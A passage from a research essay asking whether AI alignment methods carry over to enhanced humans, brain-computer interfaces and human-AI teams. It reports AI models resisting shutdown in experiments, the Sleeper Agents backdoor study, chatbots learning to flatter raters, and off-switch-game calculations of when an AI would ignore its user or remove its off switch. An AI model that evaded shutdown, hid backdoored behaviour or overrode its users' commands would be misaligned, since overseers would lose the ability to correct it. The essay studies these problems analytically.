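| Test variants | Train thousands of versions that differ in one respect | Compare people who happen to differ |

Genetic enhancement gives a laboratory even less control, because the laboratory can choose only the DNA. To choose embryos that will become decent adults, geneticists would need to know how genetic variants affect character. Millidge expects this to be at least as hard as predicting what an AI will learn from its training data. An AI company can test a guess by training another model, but a geneticist would have to create children for the purpose and wait about 20 years.

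People also differ from one another, so each enhanced person has to be aligned separately, whereas a company that has aligned one AI can run a million copies of it. Millidge counts this against people, but it can also make them safer. Suppose a programme produces 1,000 enhanced people, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. About ten will be dangerous, and the chance of more than 30 is below one in ten million. If a company runs 1,000 copies of an AI with the same 1 per cent risk, probably none will be dangerous, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 will be.

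Which of these is worse depends on what a few dangerous people could do. A commenter on Hänni's reply would accept 1 per cent of enhanced people being psychopaths, because the others could deal with them, but thinks 10 per cent would be too many. Accepting 1 per cent is reasonable if the danger is a coup, which needs many helpers. It is much less reasonable if one person could design a plague alone, because at that rate a group of 1,000 would almost certainly include someone dangerous.

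The risks may not be independent, either. If many of the people in a genetic study had cheated on its intelligence tests, the resulting score would partly select for a tendency to cheat, and this would affect every embryo chosen with it. The commenter who raised this problem suggests editing different variants in each person so that they don't all share the same fault.

An enhanced person who turned out to be dangerous would also be hard to deal with. Millidge imagines that a tenth of an enhanced generation are brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over, and he finds every response appalling, whether execution, life imprisonment or forced re-education. Fair courts imprison people only for a proven crime or conspiracy, not for their character, and a very able conspirator might leave no proof.

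Millidge concludes that if researchers can't align an AI that they can copy, edit and restart at will, they have no hope of aligning people. That conclusion follows only if people and AIs start equally far from acceptable aims. Patients are mostly safe even though hospitals can't edit a surgeon's motives, because few surgeons want to hurt anyone, and exams, colleagues and courts deal with most of the remaining risk. The powers in the table matter most when nobody has reason to trust a mind's starting aims.

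### A test for the research agendas

Millidge's list is still a useful test for alignment research. Would a method work on someone who can refuse it, whom nobody can copy or reset, and whose thoughts researchers can only partly observe? Research that depends on any of the powers in the table can't be used on enhanced people. It still applies to the AI in a human-AI team and the decoder in a BCI, because those are software.

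Training by feedback fails this test. In its usual form, a language model writes two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score r, so that

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A 88 per cent of the time. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the model learns to flatter people instead of helping them, developers can go back to a saved version and train it differently.

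Parents and employers also reward behaviour they like, but the person decides what lesson to draw. A teenager who hears the same slogan at school every day may come to believe the opposite. Millidge accepts that an AI trained by reward may also learn to behave well only when it expects a reward. But developers can search its network for signs of this and retrain it.

An implant might come closer to real feedback training. In 2002 Sanjiv Talwar and colleagues steered rats through obstacle courses by stimulating the brain's reward pathway when the animals turned the right way. No decent government would let anyone force this on a person, and a volunteer could withdraw.

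Feedback training isn't useful for people enhanced by drugs or genetics. It remains partly useful for brain-computer interfaces and human-AI teams, where it can make the software more accurate and teach an AI to refuse harmful requests, but it doesn't change the user's own aims.

Deliberately misaligned test models fail the test too. Researchers give a model a known fault to practise finding and removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. Because the researchers had planted it, they knew exactly what successful training would have removed.

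Researchers can plant a hidden aim in an AI to practise detecting it, but nobody may raise a child to be a traitor for the same purpose. Psychologists can ask volunteers to lie, but those volunteers have no harmful aim to hide. Convicted spies and fraudsters did have one, but studying them leaves out the people who were never caught. The finding that training can leave a fault hidden is still a useful warning about people. The method itself can be used only on software. In a team that pairs a person with an AI, for instance, researchers could plant a hidden aim in the AI and see whether the person notices.

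### Do people come "pre-aligned"?

Soares and Yudkowsky's institute argues the opposite on If Anyone Builds It, describing people as "pre-aligned" in ways that machines are not. People share basic motivations, and their reasoning usually makes sense to each other. Some very clever people are also very altruistic, and the institute thinks people have a chance of telling who is kind and who is somewhat sociopathic.

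These points are most convincing for people of roughly equal ability. Someone's reasoning gets harder to follow as they get further ahead, and a sociopath much cleverer than the interviewers would be harder to spot. People's shared basic motivations also include ambition and rivalry, which is why Vinge doubted that enhancing people would be safer.

Hänni gives a more precise argument. He assumes that a small change to how a mind is built makes only a fairly small change to its values. He also assumes that people who grow up in today's societies have pretty good values. Slightly modified people in slightly modified societies should then have pretty good values too.

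He compares three ways of replacing yourself with someone cleverer: taking a course in linear algebra, having gene therapy that changes a single variant, and building a new mind from scratch to take your place. He likens the last to suicide, and thinks humanity would be doing much the same if it handed its future to AI.

The smoothness assumption amounts to something like

difference in values ≤ L × difference in build

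where L is the most that values can shift for each unit of change to the mind. This guarantees something useful only if the right-hand side is small, and nobody has measured L. The argument is therefore fairly good for a person whose genome resembles those of living people. It says very little about someone seven standard deviations above average.

A large enhancement might be a series of small ones, but small changes in values can add up. Suppose each enhanced generation keeps 95 per cent of its parents' moral views and never returns to a view it has dropped. After ten generations, about 60 per cent of the original views remain, even though each generation's values seemed familiar to its parents.

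Hänni answers that human enhancement would be slow enough for people to think carefully about each step. That would help if they compared each generation with the first, and not only with its parents. Iterated embryo selection would remove this safeguard, because a laboratory could complete ten rounds of selection without anyone growing up in between.

Hänni also counts more outcomes as tolerable than most people would. He writes that if enhanced humans formed their own state and killed everyone else, the result would be very bad but still a human future, which he considers important. For the people killed, that outcome would be as complete a failure of alignment as an AI takeover.

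Millidge disputes the link between brains and values. He thinks the morals that people most want an AI to have, such as selflessness and cooperation, come mainly from culture and often conflict with people's instincts. Societies pass these morals on through language, and language models have learned them well. History supports part of his argument. The Romans had brains much like ours but widely accepted slavery, so similar brains don't guarantee similar values.

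But someone can understand a moral rule without caring about it. Maaike Cima and colleagues (2010) gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, who judged right and wrong much as other people did. A language model's good answers about ethics likewise show that it knows what is right, but they don't show how it will act when it has something to gain. And if people get most of their values from culture, enhanced children should get them that way too, since they would grow up in families and schools. Millidge's point is therefore a reason to be more hopeful about aligning AI without being less hopeful about aligning enhanced people.

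### Are cleverer people better behaved?

People already differ in intelligence, so researchers can check whether more intelligent people behave differently. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) had students take a reasoning test and then play a game in groups of people with similar scores. The students did not know how the researchers had grouped them.

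In each round, two players chose whether to cooperate. Each earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player earned 12 and the other earned 50. After each round, the pair had a 75 per cent chance of playing another.

At first, the two groups cooperated about equally often. Over the session, cooperation rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among high scorers but stayed at about 40 per cent among low scorers. The high scorers don't seem to have been kinder, since the groups gave similar answers when Proto and colleagues asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. The low scorers more often broke off a run of mutual cooperation for an immediate gain of two points.

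Cooperation was also the higher-scoring choice. Against a partner who never forgives a betrayal, a player who always cooperates earns 192 points on average, while one who defects from the start earns 125. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, this advantage shrank from 67 points to 21. Both groups then rarely cooperated, except in one unusual session. So intelligence helped people cooperate when they were likely to keep playing together, but it did not make them cooperative in general.

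Enhanced people would often know that they were cleverer than the person they were dealing with. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, tested the effect of such knowledge by showing some players roughly how their partner had scored on an intelligence test. This reduced the higher scorer's odds of opening with cooperation by more than 75 per cent, and the lower scorer more often ended up with the 12 points.

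In the games Lambrecht and colleagues studied, every student could punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate. The brighter students went back to cooperating in later games, after learning that exploitation didn't pay. An enhanced person far ahead of everyone else might never meet a partner who could teach them that lesson.

Personality studies also give little reason to expect cleverer people to be much better or worse. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. At that rate, people three standard deviations above average in intelligence would average only about a fifth of a standard deviation below the mean in psychopathy.

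Within the small overall figure, cleverer people scored slightly lower on the emotional side of psychopathy, which includes callousness, but slightly higher on the interpersonal side, which includes charm and manipulation. Michels's *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, which covers 143 studies, found no meaningful link between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others coldly). A more recent meta-analysis by Stanek and Ones did link Machiavellianism to the ability to solve new problems, according to *Grandiose narcissism associates with higher cognitive performance under stress*.

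If this pattern holds at higher levels, a generation of enhanced people would contain roughly the usual share of dangerous ones, and each of them could do more damage. The institute would be right that most enhanced people would be decent, but that wouldn't make the group safe.

### What power does to people

Great ability tends to bring power, so it also matters how power affects conduct. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues put 162 students in charge of dividing real money between themselves and one or three followers in the same room. A leader could keep the standard split, give up a little to help the followers, or take 50 extra points while the followers lost 60. Some leaders could also take 150 points while the followers lost 180.

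Leaders with one follower and no extra option made a selfish choice 39 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for leaders with three followers and the extra option. Some of the difference may be due to temptation, since the extra option paid three times as much. The loss to each follower was also smaller when three shared it.

In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues first asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, and only 3 per cent chose the selfish option. Leaders who scored high on honesty behaved better at the start, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. This result counts against plans to make enhancement safe by choosing honest people.

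The wider evidence is mixed. *Differentiating the effects of power and status on unethical behavior* (Zhang and Wei, 2024) combined 132 samples and found that power is associated with more unethical behaviour, while status, the respect a person gets from others, is associated with less. But in experiments in *Elevated power promotes prosocial behavior more than elevated status* (2025), people in powerful roles were more willing than people in high-status roles to help others when doing so would harm their own reputation. Millidge's claim about wealth has little support. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that people of higher social class are slightly more generous and cooperative.

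Whether anyone is watching may explain some of the disagreement. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 106 results from 14,871 people and found that making people feel powerful had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others. When others could see the helpful act, power increased helping by 0.75 standard deviations. When nobody could, power decreased it by an estimated 0.37, which could be due to chance. Each of these two estimates comes from at most 13 results, so the pattern is only suggestive. If it is real, people will behave worse once nobody else can understand what they are doing.

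### Treatments that change what people want

A treatment for Parkinson's disease is a counterexample to Hänni's assumption that small changes to a mind make small changes to its values. The disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, a chemical involved in movement and reward. Doctors often prescribe dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. These drugs help patients move, but some patients develop powerful new urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex.

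*The role of dopamine in risk taking* puts the rate of pathological gambling at 1.7 to 6.1 per cent among people with Parkinson's, compared with 0.9 to 2.5 per cent among the public. This is surprising because these patients have a reputation for being cautious and rigid, with little interest in novelty.

The DOMINION study is the main evidence on how common such problems are, according to *Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease*. In that study, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) examined 3,090 patients and found compulsive gambling, buying, eating or sexual behaviour in 17 per cent of those on dopamine agonists and 7 per cent of those not on them. *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey, found a rate of about 45 per cent among all patients by also counting excessive hobbies and overuse of medication.

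Most patients don't develop these problems, and it is hard to predict who will. *The Pathophysiology of Impulse control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Balarajah and Cavanna, 2013) suggests that variants of two dopamine receptors may make some people more susceptible. An enhancement drug could likewise look harmless on average while changing what a minority of users want. Trials that give healthy people a single dose of a stimulant would miss any change that took months to appear.

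A patient can stop taking a drug, which is the nearest thing to restoring an earlier version of a person. In the PRISM survey, most of the compulsive behaviours were less common among people who had stopped taking dopamine agonists than among those still on them. Nobody can do the same with a gene edit that shaped the brain before birth.

Deep brain stimulation, which sends current through electrodes implanted in the brain, can also change mood and personality. Yasin Temel and colleagues (2006) reviewed its use in Parkinson's disease and found that mania or a milder form of it was reported in 4 per cent of patients, and personality change in fewer than 0.5 per cent. Reported rates depend heavily on who is asked. When Catharine Lewis and colleagues (2015) interviewed patients and their carers, about a fifth of the patients and more than two-fifths of the carers described a change in personality.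 Their study was small, and living with a serious illness can also change people.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an online essay, argues that enhanced people could protect themselves from such changes. People can observe their own minds and notice when their values are shifting, and the author expects this ability to grow with intelligence. It might help with slow changes, but a person can notice an urge and still be unable to resist it.

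Russell Portenoy and colleagues (1986) described a woman with an electrode in her brain to treat chronic pain. She found that it also produced erotic sensations, and at worst she stimulated herself all day, neglecting her family and her hygiene. She understood the problem well enough to beg her family to limit her access to the device, but each time she soon demanded it back. Her case shows that someone can know what is happening to her and still be unable to stop, though a single case can't show how common this would be.

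### Could medicine make people kinder?

If treatments can accidentally change what people want, perhaps doctors could change it deliberately. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement would be dangerous without moral enhancement, meaning treatments that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They developed the argument in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

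Persson and Savulescu began by observing that it is easier to harm people than to help them. Almost anyone with a car could kill several people in a minute, but few of us ever get the chance to save as many. Scientific progress makes weapons more powerful and available to more people, and cleverer people would speed up that progress. Human morality, however, evolved for life in small groups. They concluded that even a tiny number of malicious people could eventually cause a catastrophe, so moral enhancement would have to reach everyone. If it became safe and effective, they thought it should be compulsory.

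The philosopher John Harris objected that this would take away the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has little value. He also thought that moral judgement depends on reasoning, so education and cognitive enhancement would improve people more than adjusting their emotions. His point about freedom is a serious objection to compulsory treatment. But intelligence and psychopathy are only weakly linked, which counts against relying on greater intelligence to make people good.

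Persson and Savulescu replied that making people more caring need not make them less free, since naturally kind people are as free as anyone else. Someone would still have to decide which motives count as better, and a government with the power to treat everyone could make people obedient while claiming to make them kind.

A more immediate problem is that no existing treatment works well enough. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015) gave healthy volunteers a single dose of the antidepressant citalopram and found that they would pay about twice as much as people on a placebo to spare themselves or a stranger electric shocks. But the study tested only one kind of choice in a laboratory, and caring more about avoiding harm isn't the same as being fair or honest.

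The hormone oxytocin once looked promising because an early experiment suggested it made people more trusting, but Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated it with far more people and found no overall effect. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011) found that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group over outsiders. An enhanced elite that became more devoted to its own members would be more dangerous to everyone else.

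Even if a better treatment for making people more moral existed, it would be hard to test. A clever person can work out which answers a kind person would give, and researchers can't test a thousand copies of that person in situations that tempt them to do wrong. Genetic selection for kindness has a similar problem, because a score based on questionnaires would partly select for people who describe themselves as kind.

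A less ambitious approach is to choose carefully whom to enhance. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* suggests looking for people who have spent long careers helping others, and suggests interviewing their close friends and relatives. It also proposes enhancing people in groups, so that nobody becomes superhuman alone. A commenter adds that the best sign may be a history of keeping promises at great personal sacrifice and with no prospect of reward. Such a record is harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire, though it comes from a time when the person had ordinary abilities and answered to other people. It can help select adults for implants or drugs, but it can't help select embryos, which have no record.

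## Does research on learning what people want carry over?

Researchers can use preference learning on any software attached to an enhanced person, though not to retrain the person. Modern brain-computer interfaces already pose a small version of the alignment problem. The decoder has to infer what the user wants from noisy signals and act on that guess, and a paralysed user may have no quick way to stop it except through the interface itself.

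The decoder can also learn the wrong thing. Someone steering a cursor to a target on the left usually looks left too, and eye movements leave electrical traces on the scalp. A decoder trained on such recordings might learn to follow the eyes. It would do well in the laboratory, but outside it the cursor would move whenever the user looked at something else. AI researchers worry about a larger version of this failure, in which a system does well in training by pursuing something that happened to accompany what its makers wanted.

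In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) guarded against this by separating the two signals. They might ask a participant to attempt a left-leg movement while the target appeared at the upper right. The cursor moved towards the target only if the decoder recognised the leg movement. Afterwards they tried to work out the target's position from the decoder's internal activity and succeeded 8 per cent of the time, no better than the 12.5 per cent expected by chance.

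### Working out a goal from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward (a score for each outcome), and the software learns behaviour that scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and works out which rewards would explain it. Most versions allow for human mistakes by assuming only that people choose better options more often than worse ones.

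Suppose a cup stands to the left of a robotic arm and a book to the right, and the user is equally likely to want either. The decoder identifies the intended direction correctly 70 per cent of the time. After three "lefts" and one "right", the odds in favour of the cup are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, a probability of 84 per cent. But if the user wants to push the cup out of the way, the software will assign a higher and higher probability to his wanting a drink, because pushing is not on its list of possible goals.

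Watching someone is often a slow way to learn what they want. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, the person and the AI receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI can gain by asking questions, and the person can gain by teaching, for instance by exaggerating a movement to make its goal obvious. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a system called AssistanceZero that helped people in the building game Minecraft, where a person's goal could be any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The result shows that software can handle far more goals than programmers could list, though Minecraft is much simpler than a person's life.

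### Sharing control with a copilot

Shared control puts such guesses to use. In its simplest form,

action = (1 − α) × the person's command + α × the AI's action

where α runs from 0, an ordinary BCI, to 1, an AI acting alone. Engineers have used shared control mainly for emergency stops, avoiding obstacles and partly automatic navigation, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control*. Downey, Weiss and colleagues (2016), in *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance*, used it to help people grasp objects.

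Lee and colleagues gave a cap of scalp electrodes and an AI "copilot" to three healthy people and a man with paralysed legs. In the cursor task, they had to move a cursor to one of eight targets and keep it there for half a second. The copilot received only the cursor's position and the decoded movements. It estimated how likely each target was to be the goal, and each target then pulled the cursor towards it in proportion to that estimate.

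The paralysed man hit targets 3.9 times as fast with the copilot, according to Christine Wei-li Lee's *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*. The copilot did not significantly change how long participants took to first touch the target. Participants still chose where to go, but the AI handled stopping on the target, which accounted for nearly all the gain. The median time needed to settle on the target after first touching it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

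In the second task, participants steered a robotic arm to pick up a particular block and put it on a particular cross. A camera located the blocks and crosses, and the copilot did the grasping and placing. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives the number of successes.

| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
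|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| First healthy participant | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Second healthy participant | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Third healthy participant | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

The man also moved four blocks to four crosses in a set order, which took him about six and a half minutes. He could correct mistakes along the way, and 93 per cent of his blocks ended up in the right place.

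This is good evidence that guessing a person's goal can make up for a poor brain signal, but only when there are few goals to choose from. The arm grasped any block that came within 2.54 centimetres, so a user had no way to signal that they only wanted to pass over one. In some early trials the copilot also took the direction of movement into account, and it once skipped the correct block and grasped a wrong one. Two other paralysed volunteers never used the copilot because the decoder could not identify their attempted leg movements. Eduardo Fernández, a neuroengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), adds that the study had only one patient and did not test everyday activities.

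A more active copilot may not be better. *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, from January 2026, cites evidence that more help from a robot makes people more successful but weakens their feeling of being in control. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) note in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* that abruptly switching control between user and robot also frustrates people.

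*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) reports similar complaints from clinicians who steered a robot through model blood vessels, in a test without brain signals. Giving the AI more autonomy did not consistently improve their results. The designers had trained the AI mainly to navigate alone, which is a different skill from helping someone else navigate. The clinicians particularly liked a mode that in effect let them set α themselves, by choosing when to hand over to the AI, and they tended to hand over early.

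### When does an AI have a reason to ask?

Handing over control is safe only if the person can take it back. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues described a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or switch it off. Such an agent also doesn't deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it develops.

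Researchers disagree about how badly today's AI lacks this property. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 13 models were told, partway through a series of maths problems, that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of them got around the shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply almost eliminated this behaviour in two of the three but left it at 72 per cent in the third, Grok 4. Another team eliminated it in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad argues that the experiment is weak evidence that an AI would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. That is fair, since the task was harmless, but a plain instruction should have been enough in every case.

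*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would have reason to leave its off switch alone. The AI can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Its goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure whether the person would like the result. If the person always judges correctly, proposing the action is never worse than taking it at once, because a veto stops only actions that would work against the AI's own goal.

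Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If the AI acts without asking, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or 7. If it asks first, the person approves the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.9 × 10, or 9.

Now suppose the decoder misreads the person's yes or no with probability e. Some good actions don't happen and some bad ones do, so asking is worth

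0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

This falls below 7 when e is greater than 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Above that, the AI expects to do better by ignoring the person, even though it wants only what the person wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version, which allows any pattern of errors. The threshold depends on the stakes and on how sure the AI already is.

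| Chance that the action is good | Value if bad | Acting unasked | Asking | Asking stops paying above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −20 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% error |
| 90% | −80 | 1 | 9 − 17e | 47% error |
| 99% | −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% error |

Error rates near 18 per cent are realistic for brain signals read without surgery. The three-person teams in BrainNet, the brain-to-brain game, made the wrong move 19 per cent of the time. Engineers can reduce this kind of error by repeating the question. If the decoder is wrong 20 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 10 per cent, which makes asking worthwhile again.

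Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. They add that this argument clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, whose judgement is sound. But if that adult gives commands through a brain-computer interface (BCI) with a bad decoder, the AI receives unreliable commands and has the same reason to disregard them as it has to disregard the toddler's. A BCI therefore needs a stop command that works regardless of the AI's calculations and preferably doesn't go through the same decoder.

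### Would perfect mind-reading help?

Better brain recordings make the person's answer more reliable, which gives the AI more reason to ask. But the AI also learns more from them about what the person wants, so it has less to ask about. In the last row of the table, the AI is 99 per cent sure of what the person wants, and a 2 per cent error rate is enough to make it stop asking.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that, in the extreme case where an AI knows everything the person knows, it can act alone without any loss to either of them. This is harmless if the AI has understood the person perfectly. But Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programming error in the AI's model of human values can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. For example, an AI that has wrongly concluded that a patient's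 deepest wish is to exercise more could treat his protests as momentary weakness, and more data on his brain might only make it more confident in that interpretation.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the dispute this has caused. Critics at Yudkowsky's institute object that uncertainty about what people want makes an AI defer only until it has learned all it can, after which any remaining mistake is permanent. The objection is a good reason not to rely on uncertainty alone. It applies less to a present-day copilot, which is far from learning all it can about its user and can be unplugged by engineers.

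When an AI and its user each know something the other doesn't, even an AI with no such error will sometimes act without asking. In an example from Garber and colleagues, an AI has code for deleting files. Only the AI knows whether the code is old or new, and only the user knows which kind the computer needs. New code crashes a computer that needs old code, but old code just fails on one that needs new code. Running old code at once and asking only about new code is worth 1.75 on average, compared with 1 for always asking. BCI users and copilots are in a similar position, because the user knows the goal while the copilot may see an obstacle that the user has missed.

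### What "merging" could mean

If merging with AI is more than using it very quickly, someone has to specify which part of the combined system comes from the person. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav suggests that this part could be values, thinking or decisions.

A person would supply values by looking at possible outcomes and signaling through the implant how desirable each one is, and the AI would pursue the best. This is preference learning with a new source of data. People would supply thinking by taking over the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong, such as long-term planning, while the software might handle the next few seconds. They would supply decisions by overwriting whatever the AI was about to do, which amounts to an off switch operated through the implant.

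An AI with different aims would have a reason to remove that switch. If the AI in the earlier example gained 10 whenever it acted, whatever happened to the person, acting would be worth 10 to it and asking only 9, because the person would veto one action in ten. niplav concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or doesn't pursue a goal as far as it can.

The connection could also give an unaligned AI a path into the brain. People have long experience with verbal manipulation, but the brain did not evolve to resist an opponent that can stimulate neurons directly. Today's implants can produce little more than flashes of light and tingles, so this danger would come from much more capable devices. A device that only reads brain activity would avoid it, although an AI could still use what it learned about a person to choose more persuasive words.

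Competition is a more ordinary problem, since companies have a reason to drop a human planner who no longer improves the AI's work. After collecting these arguments, niplav was slightly more favourable to BCI research than before, but still doubted that it offers a new way to align AI. That doubt seems justified, because all three versions of merging need a method that makes the AI respect the human part, and such a method would be just as useful if the person used a keyboard instead of a BCI.

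### Whose words are they?

Speech implants add a problem that a cursor doesn't have, because their language models can put words in a person's mouth. For each candidate sentence, a typical decoder in effect multiplies two numbers:

how likely the sentence is in English × how well it fits the recorded signals

The decoder then outputs the sentence with the highest product. Suppose a patient tries to say "I want to stop treatment". The signals fit "stop" four times as well as "start", but the language model assigns "start" nine times the probability of "stop" in this context. The decoder will output "I want to start treatment", because the product favours "start" by 9 to 4.

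A better language model will make fewer mistakes overall, but the remaining ones will sound more natural. A doctor would notice that "very decision because you will see so many jokes" is garbled, but would have no reason to check "I want to start treatment". The errors will also mostly affect people who want to say something unusual. For important statements, a decoder could show the closest alternative with a different meaning and require the user to choose.

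Users may not know whether a mistake was theirs or the device's. *Consent in flux* describes interviews with nine BCI users, who tended to blame themselves when the device got something wrong. One said of a wrong command, "I got cross with myself". In *Motor imagery-based brain-computer interfaces*, by contrast, all seven participants felt only partial or low control, and one wondered whether the computer had sometimes acted by itself.

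This matters for preference learning because the software treats a person's reactions as evidence. If a user accepts a sentence she never meant because she assumes she must have thought it, the software counts this as a success and becomes more likely to produce similar sentences.

The person and the decoder also adapt to each other. Lee and colleagues kept updating their decoder because people's brain signals drift from day to day, while users of any BCI gradually learn which mental efforts work. This is harmless when the target is a fixed circle on a screen, but what a person wants to say may change while the two adapt.

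Imagine a woman who writes blunt and friendly messages equally often. Her AI always suggests a friendly one, and she accepts it seven times in ten because rewriting is tiring. Software trained on her messages will infer that she prefers friendly ones, and after a year she may well prefer them. Assistance games usually assume that the person's reward is fixed from the start, so they can't distinguish learning a preference from creating one. A simple test would be to withhold the suggestion from one message in ten, chosen at random, and see what she writes alone. Most BCI experiments measure only whether people reach the target, so they can't show how common such shifts are.

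### Brain recordings as training data

Besides providing a richer approval signal, brain recordings could help align AI in two other ways that Long sketched, even if the AI isn't connected to anyone's brain. An AI could learn to imitate both people's sentences and the brain activity behind them, which might lead it to think more like a human. Recordings could also help rule out mistaken theories about what people value.

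Brain recordings help researchers learn a person's values only if they add to what the person could have said, and nobody has measured how much they add. In half an hour, the speech implant in Card's study produces 46 million measurements, while a fast typist produces about 18,000 bits of information. But most of the implant's measurements are noise or concern the muscles of speech.

To interpret the recordings, researchers also have to match them with something they already understand. They might show people thousands of scenes, ask how each one felt, and train a decoder on the answers. Such a decoder might detect brief unease that someone forgot to mention. It can't easily show that people are wrong about their own feelings, because it was trained to match their reports.

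A brain signal becomes less trustworthy once an AI is trying to increase it. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* includes a proposal for an AI to test people's reactions to hypothetical actions and use their thoughts as its reward. Such an AI could learn to describe its plans in ways that feel pleasant, just as chatbots trained on ratings learned to flatter. It might do this more easily than the chatbots did, because a first reaction in the brain comes before the person has thought the plan over. People often dislike something at first, such as a vaccination, but approve of it on reflection.

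Participants in the same workshop ranked the approaches most likely to help with alignment as the least feasible and slowest to develop. Brain data therefore looks most useful as a check on other methods. If someone says yes but their brain recording suggests doubt, the AI could ask again before acting.

### Verdicts by route

Preference learning carries over to brain-computer interfaces, and the best devices already use it. Corrigibility research also carries over, because a decoder is software that engineers can test and redesign. The most useful next experiments would give copilots many more possible goals, including some that their designers left off the list, and record how often users manage to stop a wrong action. None of this restrains a user who wants to do harm, and a decoder that reads intentions more accurately will help that user do it more efficiently.

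Both also carry over to human-AI teams, with the same exception for harmful users. Someone with a keyboard can say no very reliably, so the error rate e depends mainly on whether they understand what they are approving. Better decoding can't reduce errors of understanding, which will probably become more common as the AI's work gets harder to follow. The clinicians' preference for deciding when to delegate is a good starting point for design, although it comes from a task they understood well.

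Preference learning is no longer useful for people enhanced by drugs or genetics. A brilliant person can find out what others want by asking them, but she may not care. Research on corrigibility carries over only in part. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible AI to an employee who uses legal technicalities or manipulation to prevent every attempt to fire him. Nobody can design an enhanced person to want correction, but the off-switch game shows how large a penalty a rule would need. If she gains 10 by acting and 9 by asking first, a penalty of more than 1 for acting without asking is enough to change her choice, provided that someone can still impose it.

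## Does interpretability carry over to brains?

A penalty for acting without asking deters people only if they expect to be caught. Interpretability researchers hope to catch such behavior early in an AI by examining the network's internal activity. Doing the same would be very valuable with a brilliant person whose plans nobody else could follow. Some of the tools already work on brain recordings, but they are much better at detecting the words a person is about to say than what that person ultimately wants.

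### What the tools require

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, its activations, and transforms them layer by layer into a prediction of the next word. A linear probe tests whether one layer contains a particular piece of information. To look for information about truth, researchers feed the model thousands of true and false statements and record the activations x. They then choose weights w and a constant b to make this formula as accurate as possible:

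probability that the statement is true = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. If the formula also works on new statements, the layer contains the information, though the model may not use it. A probe requires labelled examples, but it can work with only some of the activations.

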